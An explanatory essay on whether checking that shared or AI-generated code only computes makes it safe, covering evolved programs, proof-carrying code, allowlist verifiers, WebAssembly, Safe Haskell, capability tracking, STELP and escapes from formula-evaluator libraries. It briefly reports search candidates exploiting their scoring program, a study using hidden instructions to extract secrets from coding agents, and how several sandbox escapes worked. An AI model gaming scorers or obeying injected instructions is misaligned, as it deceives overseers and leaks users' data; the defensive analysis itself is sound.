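# Does Checking That Shared Program Code Only Does Mathematics Make It Safe?

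## What is code that only does mathematics, and why would machines share it?

Code that only does mathematics takes in data, calculates and returns a result. It doesn't open files, contact a network, start other programs or touch anything else on the computer that runs it. Ordinary software contains a lot of such code, such as the routine that calculates the sine of an angle or the formula for a mortgage payment. It matters for computer security because machines often have to run programs from elsewhere without their owners knowing whether those programs are safe. The receiving machine, together with its owner, is the *host*, and whoever or whatever made the program is the *producer*. A host that could establish that a program contains only mathematics would rule out a large class of damage without having to trust the producer or understand the program.

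Until recently, someone had usually read a program before it ran, if only the person who wrote it. That is less certain now that AI coding agents write and change software with little supervision. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026), a joint prototype with Microsoft Research, starts from the problem that people can't review code line by line as fast as agents generate it. Automated search makes human review less certain still. It tries a great many variants of a program and keeps the one that scores best, so the result has no author in the ordinary sense. If that program then moves to another machine, nobody on the sending or receiving side has read it.

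A *pure function* is a program whose result depends only on its inputs and which changes nothing outside itself. A program that takes the sides of a rectangle, 3 and 4, and returns the length of its diagonal, 5, is a pure function if it returns 5 every time and does nothing else. If it also adds each pair of numbers to a file, the answer is still 5, but writing to the file is a *side effect*, which is anything a program does besides returning a result. A program's *authority* is the set of side effects it is able to cause. An ordinary script for computing diagonals, run from someone's user account, usually has the authority to delete that person's photographs, even if none of its code does so.

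### Programs that come out of a search

In evolutionary search, a computer keeps a population of programs, copies some of them and alters the copies. A *scoring program* then runs each altered copy on a test problem and scores the result. Copies that score well become parents in the next round, others are discarded, and the cycle repeats, often many thousands of times. An *evolved program* is a program found this way.

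Older systems made the alterations at random. Now a language model writes them, an approach that became widely known with Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the system with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. The task is to join 50 points with as many lines as possible without forming triangles or four-sided loops. A conventional search would start from some graph, add or remove one line at a time, and keep the changes that help. AlphaEvolve instead searches among Python programs that produce graphs. The language model receives a few of the better programs and writes modified versions. The scoring program then runs each version, counts the lines in its graph and deducts points for forbidden shapes. Searching among programs helps because many of the best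 mathematical objects can be described by short programs, while most mediocre ones cannot.

For harder problems, Georgiev and colleagues mostly had the system evolve programs that search for a good object. Each candidate program runs for a fixed time, for instance 100 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds. The method already includes a limited kind of sharing, because a program can start from the best object that earlier candidates found, and searches that run in parallel build on one another's discoveries.

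The loop does not require anyone to read a program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a workflow in which a person supplies instructions, a first example and a scoring program. The system then generates code, compiles it, scores it, and returns only top-ranked correct programs to its database. "Correct" means that the program passed the tests the person wrote, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that candidates sometimes raise their scores by exploiting the scoring program.

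Companies already use programs produced by this kind of search. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a progress report on the system's first year, describes an evolved rule for reorganising stored data in Spanner, Google's distributed database, which cut the volume of redundant writes by 20%. The logistics company FM Logistic improved route efficiency by 10.4% over a solution that engineers had already heavily optimised. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview for outside customers, and Google opened the system to general use in July 2026. In *Google Cloud makes AlphaEvolve generally available*, Mitchell (2026) reports that customers supply a starting algorithm and a scoring rule and run the generated candidates themselves, so each customer is a host in the sense above. AlphaEvolve can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, so a candidate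 can in principle contain anything the language allows, including file access, and any restriction to mathematics must come from outside the search.

### AutoML-Zero: sharing in a language with nothing but mathematics

An older system took the opposite course and included only mathematics in its language. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested whether evolution, starting from empty programs and elementary operations, could find complete machine-learning algorithms, which are programs that improve their predictions by studying labelled examples. They chose 65 operations that a school curriculum might cover before calculus.

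| What the operations do | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | `no_op` |
| Arithmetic on single numbers | 6 | `s2 = s3 + s0` |
| Trigonometry | 6 | `s5 = sin(s4)` |
| Exponential, logarithm, step function | 5 | `s0 = log(s3)` |
| Arithmetic on vectors and matrices | 26 | `m9 = transpose(m3)` |
| Minimum and maximum | 6 | `v4 = minimum(v3, v9)` |
| Mean and standard deviation | 6 | `s2 = mean(v2)` |
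| Storing a constant | 3 | `s2 = 0.1` |
| Drawing random numbers | 6 | `s4 = uniform(-1, 1)` |

The letters refer to a small memory divided into three parts: `s` for scalars (single numbers), `v` for vectors (lists of numbers) and `m` for matrices (rectangular grids of numbers). In the main experiment, a program had 8 scalar, 14 vector and 3 matrix addresses. Every instruction names an operation, the addresses it reads and the address it writes, and the operation fixes the type of each address. Multiplying a matrix by a vector, for example, gives a vector, so the result can go only into a vector address. A program can refer only to these addresses. It cannot name a file, because no instruction takes a file name.

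Each program consists of three component functions, called Setup, Predict and Learn. The scoring program sets all memory to zero and runs Setup once. For each training example, it places the example's features in `v0`, runs Predict, reads the prediction from `s1`, places the correct label in `s0`, and runs Learn, which can adjust the memory in the light of the error. It then runs Predict alone on a separate set of examples and measures the error there. All the repetition sits in this fixed outer code; the evolved functions are plain lists of instructions, without loops. In one experiment the search rediscovered a small neural network, and the whole of its Predict function reads:

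```
v6 = dot(m1, v0)
v7 = maximum(0, v6)
s1 = dot(v7, v4)
```

The first line multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, the next replaces negative values with zero, and the last combines what remains into a single prediction. For this experiment, Real and colleagues let Predict use only three of the 65 operations: two kinds of product and a maximum. Those three form a small *allowlist*, a list of permitted operations with everything else refused, and the full table of 65 is a longer one. AutoML-Zero is also a *closed language*, one in which neither a programmer nor a random mutation can express a side effect on the host.

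Each search process picked ten programs at random from its population, copied the best one, usually changed the copy randomly (by inserting or deleting an instruction, scrambling a whole function, or altering one address or constant), and discarded the oldest program in the population. Many of these processes ran side by side and traded programs. Typical experiments used between 100 and 1,000 worker processes, and the main one used 10,000. After every 100 to 10,000 evaluations, a worker uploaded 50 programs, half of its population, to a central server and received 50 others that the server had sampled at random from all the workers. The worker then ran, scored and mutated them like its own. Each processor core could evaluate between 2,000 and 10,000 programs a second, which is too fast for people to review them.

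When tested on telling apart two kinds of object in small photographs, the best evolved program reached 84.06% accuracy, compared with 82.22% for a conventional two-layer neural network and 77.65% for a simpler linear method. Working out how the program did this took considerable effort. Software first removed instructions that had no influence on the result, and the researchers then deleted or rearranged others to see which ones mattered. People could read the program, but only after the search was over, and only because they were willing to spend the time on one program out of an enormous number.

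An AutoML-Zero program is still not quite a pure function. Six of the operations draw random numbers, so the same program can give different results from the same inputs. When Real and colleagues supplied only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 searches produced programs that used these operations to add noise to their own calculations, which helps to prevent a model from memorising its examples. None of the 30 control searches, with 800 examples, did so.

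Memory also persists between calls. Setup leaves starting values there for Predict to use, and Learn changes them, so Predict's answer depends on what ran earlier as well as on the current input. Because of this, a few harmless-looking arithmetic instructions made the best evolved program behave differently in use than in training. At the end of each Predict, it replaced its current weights with the sum of all its earlier weights, and at the start of each Learn it put the current ones back. The swap had no effect during training, where Predict and Learn alternate. Learn never runs during validation, so from the second example onwards the program predicted with the summed weights.

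Neither the random numbers nor the memory gives a program access to the host's files or network. Because the scoring program clears the memory before each evaluation, one program cannot leave data there for the next. A designer who wanted strict purity could pass the random numbers and the old memory in as inputs and return the new memory as part of the result. But a host that needs the same answer every time must require that explicitly, because a language without side effects on the outside world does not guarantee it.

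AutoML-Zero shows that useful programs can evolve and circulate automatically in a language that contains only mathematics. But it leaves open how secure such sharing would be among strangers, because all the workers belonged to one experiment and no producer was trying to harm a host.

### A market among machines that distrust each other

Adam Chlipala, an MIT computer scientist who works on tools for proving software correct, considered sharing between strangers in his 2026 paper *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix*. He proposes that AI agents exchange code along with machine-checkable proofs that it meets stated requirements. His model is the way bacteria pass genes directly to one another as well as to their offspring. An agent that lacked a skill would acquire a module and copy it unchanged into its own software, whereas a person has to learn the skill slowly and from the beginning. The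 agent could replace the module as soon as a better version appeared. The module would also remain a distinct part of the system, which makes the system easier to inspect than a brain, where a skill is probably spread over many places.

The obstacle is that the seller may not have the buyer's interests at heart. Today's usual protection is a digital signature, which confirms where code came from. Chlipala points out that the sender may still intend harm, or an attacker may have taken over an honest sender. Even if everyone involved means well, the code may contain a mistake that shows up only in rare circumstances, which may include the buyer's. He cites the event-stream incident, in which a new maintainer took over a popular JavaScript package and added a vulnerability that took effect only in specific situations connected with bitcoin. The maintainer's signature on that code would have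 been genuine. A proof concerns the code itself, and the buyer can check it without trusting the seller.

Chlipala expects this kind of sharing to speed up technical progress because proofs make other people's ideas easier to judge, an argument he sets out more fully in an earlier essay, *Formal Verification the Ultimate Fitness Function*. Natural selection may take an animal's whole lifetime to show that it was unfit. Engineers' tests are quicker but cover only the situations they thought of trying. A company that wants to adopt a competitor's invention needs someone nearly as expert as the inventor to work through it, and an unscrupulous competitor might even publish bad ideas to mislead its rivals. A proof covers every situation within its terms, and checking it is comparatively easy even if finding it was hard. Once ideas are this easy to vet, agents can try different ways of generating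 them and sell the best results to one another, even to rivals. Chlipala envisages a "global marketplace for agent self-improvement" that runs much faster than the human economy. Programs would circulate as they do in AutoML-Zero, but without a single owner.

CryptOpt, a project Chlipala took part in, is a small-scale working example. It makes small changes to the low-level code of cryptographic routines, such as reordering instructions, then times each version on the actual processor and keeps the fastest. A separate checker then establishes that this version computes the same mathematical function as the original. Chlipala and his collaborators proved the checker itself correct, so nobody has to trust the search. The resulting code set some speed records.

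CryptOpt is an easier case than most, though, because everyone agrees on exactly which function a cryptographic routine has to compute. Few of the skills an agent might want to buy are defined so clearly. Chlipala concedes that choosing the right specification is still hard, and that a proof of the wrong property can leave the buyer worse off than no proof by creating a false sense of security. The argument about speed also assumes that vetting is what holds progress back. Easier vetting would probably make much less difference in a field that is waiting for laboratory results or a good idea.

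The market does not exist yet, but the problem it addresses would arise without it. In another essay in the same series, Chlipala expects the cost of rewriting large bodies of software to fall so far that organisations will routinely regenerate all their code without people auditing the result. Such an organisation would receive unread programs from its own tools, much as a buyer in the market would receive them from a stranger.

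### What the host has to establish

Before a host can check a program, it has to choose a *safety policy*, the exact property that it requires of the program. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes an arrangement in which the core of an operating system publishes such a policy, and outsiders who want it to run their code have to show that the code complies. A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* presented the idea for host systems in general. For programs like those of AutoML-Zero, a policy might require that the program use only the 65 listed operations and write only to the memory addresses set aside for it. This policy does not cover the quality of the program's predictions.

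A *verifier* is a program that decides, before another program runs, whether it meets the policy. It is *sound* if it never accepts a program that violates the policy. For the policy "does not alter files", a verifier that accepts only programs made up entirely of additions is sound, because additions do not alter files, but it rejects every harmless program that contains a multiplication. A verifier that accepts any program without the word "delete" in it is unsound, because a program can also destroy a file by overwriting it. Soundness therefore means rejecting some harmless programs, which a host can reasonably accept when the producer might be hostile.

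Even a sound verifier's guarantee holds only if the software and hardware it depends on, called the *trusted base*, are correct. The software that carries out the 65 operations must multiply when the instruction is `dot` and do nothing else, the operating system must keep programs out of one another's memory, and the processor must execute instructions as its manual describes. The trusted base usually also includes compilers, which translate readable source code into instructions for the processor. In *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala retells a 1984 demonstration by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Someone modifies a compiler to insert a backdoor whenever it translates one particular program, and to insert the same modification whenever it translates a new version of itself. After installing the altered compiler, the attacker restores the compiler's original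 source code. The backdoor then reappears every time the program is compiled, although neither the program's source code nor the compiler's contains any trace of it. A host that checked the source code would find only mathematics but would still run the backdoor.

Anyone who calls a shared program safe because it only does mathematics is making three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- **The program only computes.** This claim concerns the code. It holds if the language has no means of expressing a side effect, or if a sound verifier has accepted the program under a policy that forbids side effects.
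- **The enforcement works.** This claim concerns the host's own verifier and runtime, and everything else in the trusted base. If the interpreter writes past the end of a vector because of a programming error, a list of permitted operations may be enough to take over the machine.
- **The answers are harmless to use.** This claim concerns what people or other programs do with the result. A program that calculates the dose of a drug can consist of nothing but arithmetic, run on a flawless interpreter, and return ten times the right amount.

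## How can a host check that a program only computes?

A host can accept only programs written in a very small language and check every instruction before running any. One such language has four memory cells, `c0` to `c3`, each holding one number. It has seven operations: `set` stores a constant, `add`, `sub` and `mul` do arithmetic, `min` and `max` pick the smaller or larger of two numbers, and `sqrt` takes a square root. The host puts the inputs in `c0` and `c1`, sets the other two cells to zero, runs the program and reads the answer from `c3`.

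The verifier works through the program as follows.

1. It parses the text. Every line must consist of a cell, an equals sign, an operation and its arguments, and the verifier rejects a line that contains anything else.
2. It looks up the operation in the list of seven and checks that the line has the right number of arguments.
3. It checks that every cell number lies between 0 and 3.
4. If every line passes, it hands the parsed instructions to the interpreter. Otherwise it discards the whole program.

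The program that computes the diagonal of a rectangle has four instructions. The last column shows the number each stores when the sides are 3 and 4.

| Instruction | Verifier's decision | Stores |
|---|---|---|
| `c2 = mul c0 c0` | Accept: `mul` is on the list and has two arguments; cells 2 and 0 exist | 9 |
| `c3 = mul c1 c1` | Accept: same operation; cells 3 and 1 exist | 16 |
| `c3 = add c2 c3` | Accept: `add` is on the list and has two arguments; cells 3 and 2 exist | 25 |
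| `c3 = sqrt c3` | Accept: `sqrt` is on the list and has one argument; cell 3 exists | 5 |

The next program fails on two of its lines.

| Instruction | Verifier's decision |
|---|---|
| `c2 = mul c0 c0` | Accept |
| `c7 = add c2 c1` | Reject: there is no cell 7 |
| `c3 = write c2` | Reject: `write` is not on the list |
| `c3 = sqrt c2` | Accept |

In practice a verifier can stop at the second line, because one bad instruction is enough to discard the whole program. The bad address matters because the four cells sit next to other data in the host's memory. In a language such as C, storing a number in the eighth cell of a four-cell array overwrites whatever is there, which could be part of the interpreter. The verifier contains no description of what `write` might do, and would reject it simply because it isn't an allowed operation. It would reject `delete`, a misspelt `sqrt` or an operation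 invented next year for the same reason.

The interpreter is a loop with seven branches, one for each operation. Every branch does a calculation and stores one number in one cell. No branch contains code for writing files, so if a faulty verifier missed a `write`, the interpreter would have no code to run for it. A missed `c7` could do real damage, so a careful implementer has the interpreter check addresses again.

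An accepted instruction changes only one of the four cells, so a program made of accepted instructions, however long, changes nothing outside those cells. No operation reads a clock or draws a random number, and the host resets the cells before each run, so the answer depends only on the inputs. These two properties make the program a pure function. The argument also requires every operation to have a defined result for every input. For instance, the square root of a negative number must give a fixed result, such as the special value "not a number" that processors already provide.

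The check also takes little computation. Each instruction needs at most five tests: one for the operation, one for the number of arguments and three for the cells. The diagonal program needs 19 tests, and a program of a million instructions needs at most five million, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the program. A check for the 65 operations that Real and colleagues used would need a longer list, but the work would grow in the same way.

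### Why Rice's theorem does not forbid this

Rice's theorem seems to rule out any such check. In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program in a general-purpose language, whether that program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, as is the case for "never writes a file".

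No verifier can tell for every program whether it will write a file. Suppose one could. Any calculation that writes no files and might run forever, such as a search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture, can be given a final line that writes a file. The combined program writes a file if and only if the calculation finishes, so the verifier could tell whether any calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

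The allowlist check escapes the theorem because it asks about the program's text. "Contains only these seven operations and these four cells" is something a verifier can always settle by reading to the end. Behaviour is a different matter, as this program in a richer language shows:

```
if x * x < 0: write x to a file
```

The condition is never true for ordinary numbers, so the program never writes anything. An allowlist verifier rejects it anyway because it contains `write`. Rice's theorem rules out a verifier that is right about the behaviour of every program, but a verifier can still be sound if its only errors are rejections of harmless programs.

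The check still works when programs contain loops, because every step is still one of the permitted operations. It does not limit how long a program runs, and a host can no longer always tell whether a program with loops and unlimited memory will finish.

The check depends on every permitted operation being harmless for all possible arguments. Suppose the host adds an eighth operation called `log`, for the logarithm, and a programmer mistakenly connects it to a library function that adds a line to a log file. The verifier still works as designed and accepts programs that use `log`, but those programs now write to the disk. A person has to establish that each operation is harmless, but only once, when adding it to the list. The verifier then checks that each program uses only operations on the list.

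*System M* (2015), a logic for reasoning about programs that run an adversary's code, includes this step as a formal rule. If untrusted code can act only through certain interfaces, and every action they allow has some property, then everything the code does has that property, whatever the code is. The rule does not specify how the host confines the code. The host can check the code before running it, check each action as it runs, or rely on hardware.

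### What a richer language costs

The mini-language cannot handle text, store a list of unknown length or repeat a step until a condition holds. Hosts that need more can choose among several methods, which differ in how much they prove and how much software the host must trust.

| Method | What the check establishes | What the host has to trust | What programs lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting a closed language | Every instruction is on the list and uses only existing cells | A small verifier and interpreter | Everything the list leaves out |
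| Validating bytecode with no imports | The code is well formed and has no connection to the host | The validator and the runtime, which often includes a compiler | Files, network, clock and outside randomness |
| Types that record side effects | A function with a pure type causes no side effects | A large compiler and many libraries | Features that bypass the types |
| Restricting a general language | The program uses only permitted syntax; further checks happen as it runs | The restricting software, plus the original language and its libraries | Whatever the host's configuration excludes |

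All four methods also depend on the operating system and the processor.

### Bytecode with no imports

WebAssembly is a low-level code format (bytecode) that all major browsers can run and that compilers can produce from C, Rust and many other languages. Its instructions do arithmetic, move data within the program's own memory and control which instruction comes next. None of them opens a file or sends a message. To do either, a WebAssembly program, called a *module*, must call a function that the host supplies, and it must declare every such function in its import list. According to the official standard, W3C's *WebAssembly Core Specification* (2024), a module can interact with its environment only by calling imported functions. A module with an empty import list therefore has no means of causing a side effect, and the host can check this by reading the list.

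The host also has to validate the module's code, because malformed code could make the runtime misbehave. Rossberg, Titzer and colleagues (2018), in *Bringing the Web Up to Speed with WebAssembly*, describe validation as a type check. WebAssembly has four basic types of number, and instructions take their operands from a stack. In the sequence

```
i32.const 3
i32.const 4
i32.add
```

the validator notes that the first two lines each put a 32-bit integer on the stack, and that `i32.add` replaces two such integers with one. If the second line supplied a floating-point number instead, the validator would reject the module. It needs only one pass through the code, and Rossberg and colleagues measured speeds of 75 to 150 megabytes a second. As in the mini-language, the cost grows in proportion to length. One difference is that a WebAssembly program can calculate a memory address while it runs,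 so the runtime has to make sure that each access stays within bounds.

Rossberg and colleagues also proved that the type system is sound, which means a valid program either finishes with values of the expected types, stops with an error called a trap, or runs forever. WebAssembly's *Type Soundness*, an appendix to the specification, adds that such a program reads and writes only the memory locations it explicitly defines. Watt, in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, turned the original pen-and-paper proof into one that a computer can check, and built a verified interpreter and type checker. The work uncovered a few minor errors in the draft specification.

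This is much stronger evidence than testing could supply, but it covers only the language as specified. For speed, most runtimes compile WebAssembly into processor instructions, and the compiler can contain mistakes that no proof about the language rules out. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (Seidler, Krause and Ulbrich, 2025) calls verifying these runtimes an open question. A host that wants the strongest guarantee can use a verified interpreter, but programs will run more slowly. On the small processors that Seidler and colleagues study, interpreters typically take more than ten times as long as native code.

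A strict host should insist on an empty import list, because modules can import memory and variables as well as functions. If a module shares memory with another program, writing to that memory is a side effect even if the module calls no host function. This rule would exclude many programs that only do mathematics, because compilers often add imports from WASI, a standard set of functions for files, clocks and similar services, just so that a program can print an error message. WASI's *Security* page explains that a module starts with no access to the outside world and can do only what the host explicitly grants. A host could therefore supply a printing function that does nothing, but it would have to inspect each such substitute as carefully as an operation on an allowlist.

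Even a module without imports may not be a pure function. As in AutoML-Zero, memory persists between calls, so the host must start a fresh copy of the module for each calculation. Rossberg and colleagues also list a few ways results can vary between machines. For example, processors differ in the exact bits they use for "not a number", and a request for more memory may succeed on one machine and fail on another.

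### Types that record side effects

In some programming languages, the compiler tracks side effects. A Haskell function of type `Double -> Double` takes a number and returns a number. If it also reads or writes files, its type must be `Double -> IO Double`, and the compiler rejects code that performs such an action inside a `Double -> Double` function. A host can therefore ask for a function of type `Double -> Double` and leave the check to the compiler. The producer can still use lists, text and recursion inside that function.

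Ordinary Haskell, however, contains deliberate loopholes such as `unsafePerformIO`, which carries out an action with side effects and returns the result as if it came from a pure function. Safe Haskell, an extension of the compiler GHC, closes these loopholes by banning some features and restricting others. The extension's manual, GHC's *Safe Haskell*, states that any function with a pure type is guaranteed to be pure. A module written in the safe language may still contain functions marked `IO`, so the host must also require a pure type.

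The guarantee also depends on libraries. The original paper, also called *Safe Haskell*, gives the example of ByteString, a library that contains unsafe code but is safe to use from outside. The author of such a library can label it "Trustworthy", and GHC accepts the label without checking it. An optional setting lets the host choose which packages to trust, but does not check them. GHC's documentation also warns that compiling a program can itself be dangerous, because the compiler can be made to start other programs while it works. A host that compiles a stranger's source code therefore needs to protect itself before the type check finishes.

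The deeper problem, according to the participant who opened *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, an online discussion among Haskell developers, is that GHC's developers have to mark each unsafe feature as forbidden. They failed to do so for one called `DerivingVia` until May 2021. As Haskell grows, any unsafe new feature is available to untrusted code until somebody notices that it is unsafe. Such an oversight makes Safe Haskell's compiler accept unsafe code, whereas in a closed language it would make the verifier reject safe code.

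Another participant complained that library authors attach the Trustworthy label to all sorts of unsafe code. A defender replied that most of these authors never run untrusted programs, so they have little reason to maintain the labels. That may excuse the design, but it doesn't help a host that has to rely on the labels.

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that records effects in more detail. It uses an experimental feature of the language Scala 3 to control code written by AI agents. A *capability* is an object that gives access to something, such as an open file, and the compiler records in each function's type which capabilities the function uses. A pure function from text to text has the type `String -> String`, whereas one that uses the file `f` has the type `String ->{f} String`, so the host can require one part of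 a program to be pure and let another part read and write particular files. A "safe mode" bans features that would make the compiler lose track of capabilities, and it lets code use only the parts of the standard library that the compiler's developers regard as safe.

To test the system, Odersky and colleagues gave agents a software project containing secret files. The agents could process the secrets only with pure functions, which cannot print or send them. The researchers ran 131 trials with each of two language models, many with hidden instructions designed to extract the secrets, and no secret appeared in an agent's output. Without this protection, one of the models, MiniMax M2.5, revealed secrets in 8 of the 11 trials in which the user asked for them outright or under a false pretext.

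The compiler stopped everything the agents tried in these trials. The trials are weaker evidence about an attacker who looks for mistakes in the compiler itself. The design relies on the compiler, the runtime and a library of about 1,000 lines being correct. The results on expressive power are more directly useful. On simulated customer-service tasks, agents that wrote Scala under these restrictions scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than agents using ordinary tools. On repairing real software they did slightly worse, solving 41.7% of the problems compared with 43.3%.

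### Cutting Python down to size

Language models mostly write Python, so a host may prefer to restrict Python instead of asking for another language. *STELP* (Shinde, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the bank Capital One that does this. The system parses a program into a *syntax tree*, which shows how the parts of each statement fit together, and compares the tree with a subset of Python the host has chosen. It then translates the program into a controlled version, which it executes one statement at a time with extra checks.

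Some of those checks happen only when the program reaches the line in question. In one example from Shinde and colleagues, a program searches Wikipedia, adds something to a database and then tries to open a network connection. STELP blocks the connection, but the database has already changed. The verifier for the mini-language would have rejected the program before running any of it. This difference matters a great deal for a host that wants no side effects, although it would matter less if the host's configuration contained no operations like the database call.

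The configuration in the published safety test also permits much more than pure mathematics. It allows loops, function definitions, about 25 built-in functions and eight standard libraries. The built-in functions include `print`, which has a side effect. Programs can also look up the attributes of objects, a feature that has defeated many attempts to restrict Python. A host could choose a much shorter list, but it would still have to understand what each entry can do in a language that was not designed to confine programs.

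Shinde and colleagues tested STELP on 164 harmless programs and 470 unsafe ones, which they made by having a language model insert known kinds of flaws into the harmless programs. STELP blocked all the unsafe programs and correctly ran 98.1% of the harmless ones. CodeShield, a Meta tool that searches code for suspicious patterns, blocked 68% of the unsafe programs and allowed 93% of the harmless ones. An allowlist plausibly works better than a list of bad patterns, which fits the recorded reasons for STELP's blocks. In 311 cases, the program had called a function that was not on the allowlist. But in another 30, the recorded reason was an ordinary error, such as division by zero, which would also have stopped the program in normal Python.

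The perfect score is much weaker evidence than a proof of soundness. The researchers built the configuration by finding the fewest permissions that would let the harmless programs in the same collection run, then tuned it a little further. The unsafe programs came from a model following a list of standard flaws, not from an attacker who had studied STELP. A new collection of harmless programs would probably need functions that the configuration doesn't allow, and allowing them would give attackers more functions to exploit.

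The slowdown was usually small, with a median of 0.19 milliseconds per program and a worst case of 520 milliseconds. The loss of expressive power may also matter less for a language model than for human programmers. When STELP blocked a program, it sent an explanation to the model, which rewrote the code to fit the rules. This succeeded with fewer than two retries in 90.2% of cases. A small, restricted language that people would find tiresome can therefore be practical when a model writes the code, which makes it easier for a host to require one.

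## Why do libraries for evaluating formulas safely keep failing?

An *expression evaluator* is a library that reads a formula written as text and computes its value. Given the text `2 * x + 1` and the value 3 for `x`, it returns 7. Web applications, scientific programs and AI tools include such libraries so that users can type in their own formulas. JavaScript and Python have a built-in function, `eval`, that can do this, but it will run any code, including code that deletes files. An expression evaluator should do the arithmetic and reject everything else.

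In 2025 and 2026, security researchers found ways to bypass the restrictions in three of these libraries. The CVE numbers in the table come from a public catalogue of software flaws, and severity is scored from 0 to 10.

| Library and flaw | Made public | Severity | What an attacker could do | First fixed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asteval (Python), two flaws | 23 and 24 January 2025 | 8.4 each | Run any code | 1.0.6 |
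| expr-eval (JavaScript), CVE-2025-12735 | 4 November 2025 | 9.8 | Run any code | 3.0.1 of a successor, expr-eval-fork |
| simpleeval (Python), CVE-2026-32640 | 13 March 2026 | 9.8 | Reach modules that control the system | 1.0.5 |
| asteval (Python), CVE-2026-55244 | 14 September 2026 | 5.0 | Stop the calling program | 1.0.9 |

### How formulas got out

The library's own description, npm's *JavaScript Expression Evaluator*, presents expr-eval as a safer and more mathematical alternative to `eval`. It had more than 800,000 downloads a week, according to TechRadar's *An incredibly popular JavaScript library might have some worrying malware issues*. A host gives expr-eval a formula and an object containing the variables' values. That object can also contain functions, and expr-eval did not restrict which functions a formula could call. An attacker who could add their own function to the object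 could therefore run commands on the host, as CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability in expr-eval JavaScript library can lead to arbitrary code execution* (2025) explains. The fix added an allowlist of safe functions and required hosts to register any others.

*simpleeval 1.0.3* (Fairhead, 2024) is meant for everyday uses, such as an alarm whose owner sets the volume with a formula that depends on the time of day. The host can pass in values by name, and some hosts passed in whole modules, which are Python's packages of related functions. A module that uses another module usually keeps a reference to it, and simpleeval let formulas follow such references. A formula could therefore reach modules that control the operating system or the Python interpreter. *GHSA-44vg-5wv2-h2hg* (OSV, 2026), an entry in an open vulnerability database, lists Python's `statistics` module and the numerical library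 numpy among the modules that made this possible. Formulas could also pass dangerous functions to harmless ones, which would then call them. A host that passed in only numbers was not exposed through its modules.

Version 1.0.5 rejects modules unless the host puts them in a special wrapper. The host can give the wrapper a list of permitted contents. Without a list, the code in Debian's *simpleeval.py* permits everything public in the module except a few forbidden names.

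The third library, asteval, grew out of two scientific programs, one of which fits curves to data. Newville (2026), in *asteval 1.0.10*, describes it as a "safe(ish)" evaluator with an emphasis on mathematics, but users can also write loops and define functions. The interpreter stored these functions in parsed form, and one of the January 2025 flaws let an attacker tamper with the stored version. GitLab's *GHSA-vp47-9734-prjw* (2025) classes this as a gap between the time of checking and the time of use, so the code that runs may differ from the code that was checked.

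The other January flaw, described in GitLab's *CVE-2025-24359* (2025), involved string formatting, a feature for inserting values into text. Formatting can look up parts of a value while inserting it, so it gives access to more than the text it produces. According to asteval's *Releases*, Newville had already banned one formatting method and tightened another in July 2024, after an audit by IBM security researchers. Six months later, William Khem Marquez found a way through the tightened method.

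### Full control and disruption

An attacker who can run any code can do whatever the program that called the library can do, including reading a customer database if the program has access to one. The flaw of September 2026 was much milder. Python reports errors by raising *exceptions*, and asteval caught the ordinary kinds so that a faulty formula would not disturb the calling program. But it also let formulas raise several special exceptions that it did not catch, including the ones Python uses to end a program, so a formula could shut down the application around it. OSV's *CVE-2026-55244* (2026) rates the effect on availability as high and lists no effect on the secrecy or integrity of data.

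GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Asteval package* includes another asteval flaw from 2026, which let a formula read and write the calling program's memory through numpy. This amounts to full control, and it worked with the default settings wherever numpy was installed.

The severity scores are a poor guide to the differences between the serious flaws. The ratings behind simpleeval's 9.8 and asteval's 8.4 differ only in that the first assumes an attacker who comes in over a network and the second assumes one with local access. Assessors disagree even about a single flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12735* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives expr-eval 9.8, whereas OSV's *GHSA-jc85-fpwf-qm7x* (2025) treats the attack as local and gives 8.6 on a newer version of the scale. The risk to a particular host depends on who supplies the formulas and the variables. If strangers can send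 formulas to asteval through a public web page, its lower score is no reason to worry less.

### Why every value is a possible way out

In the mini-language with seven operations, every value is a number. `sqrt` is a branch in the interpreter, which a program can use but not examine. In Python, numbers, functions and modules are all objects, with named parts called attributes. A program can follow attributes from an object to its type, from a function to the variables of the module that defined it, and from a module to other modules. These connections are useful to programmers, and Python's own tools depend on them, but an evaluator that gives a formula one ordinary value may also be giving it a route to the rest of the language.

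Both Python libraries start from the full language and try to cut every such route. For example, they refuse attributes whose names begin and end with a double underscore, along with a list of other attributes and functions known to be dangerous. According to asteval's documentation, such a list "cannot be guaranteed to be complete". A new release of Python or numpy can add a route, and so can any object the host passes in. Haskell developers complained of the same weakness in Safe Haskell.

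Limiting the language features a program can use does not make it safe if it can still call powerful libraries. According to the documentation of RestrictedPython, another tool for running a subset of Python, its restricted compiler is not a sufficient sandbox because code can still call libraries. The host also has to control which libraries the code can reach.

Formulas in expr-eval could reach the rest of JavaScript because their variables could hold ordinary JavaScript functions. The library looks like a closed language because it has its own parser and a small syntax, rather than a cut-down version of JavaScript. But limiting the operations in a language does not close it unless the values are equally limited.

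### Numerical libraries contain more than mathematics

A host that allows formulas to use all of numpy also gives them access to files. Scientists use numpy for calculation, but they also need to load measurements and save results, so it has functions that read files, and its arrays have a method that writes their contents to disk. By default, asteval makes many numpy functions available if numpy is installed. It also offers a version of Python's `open` function that can only read files.

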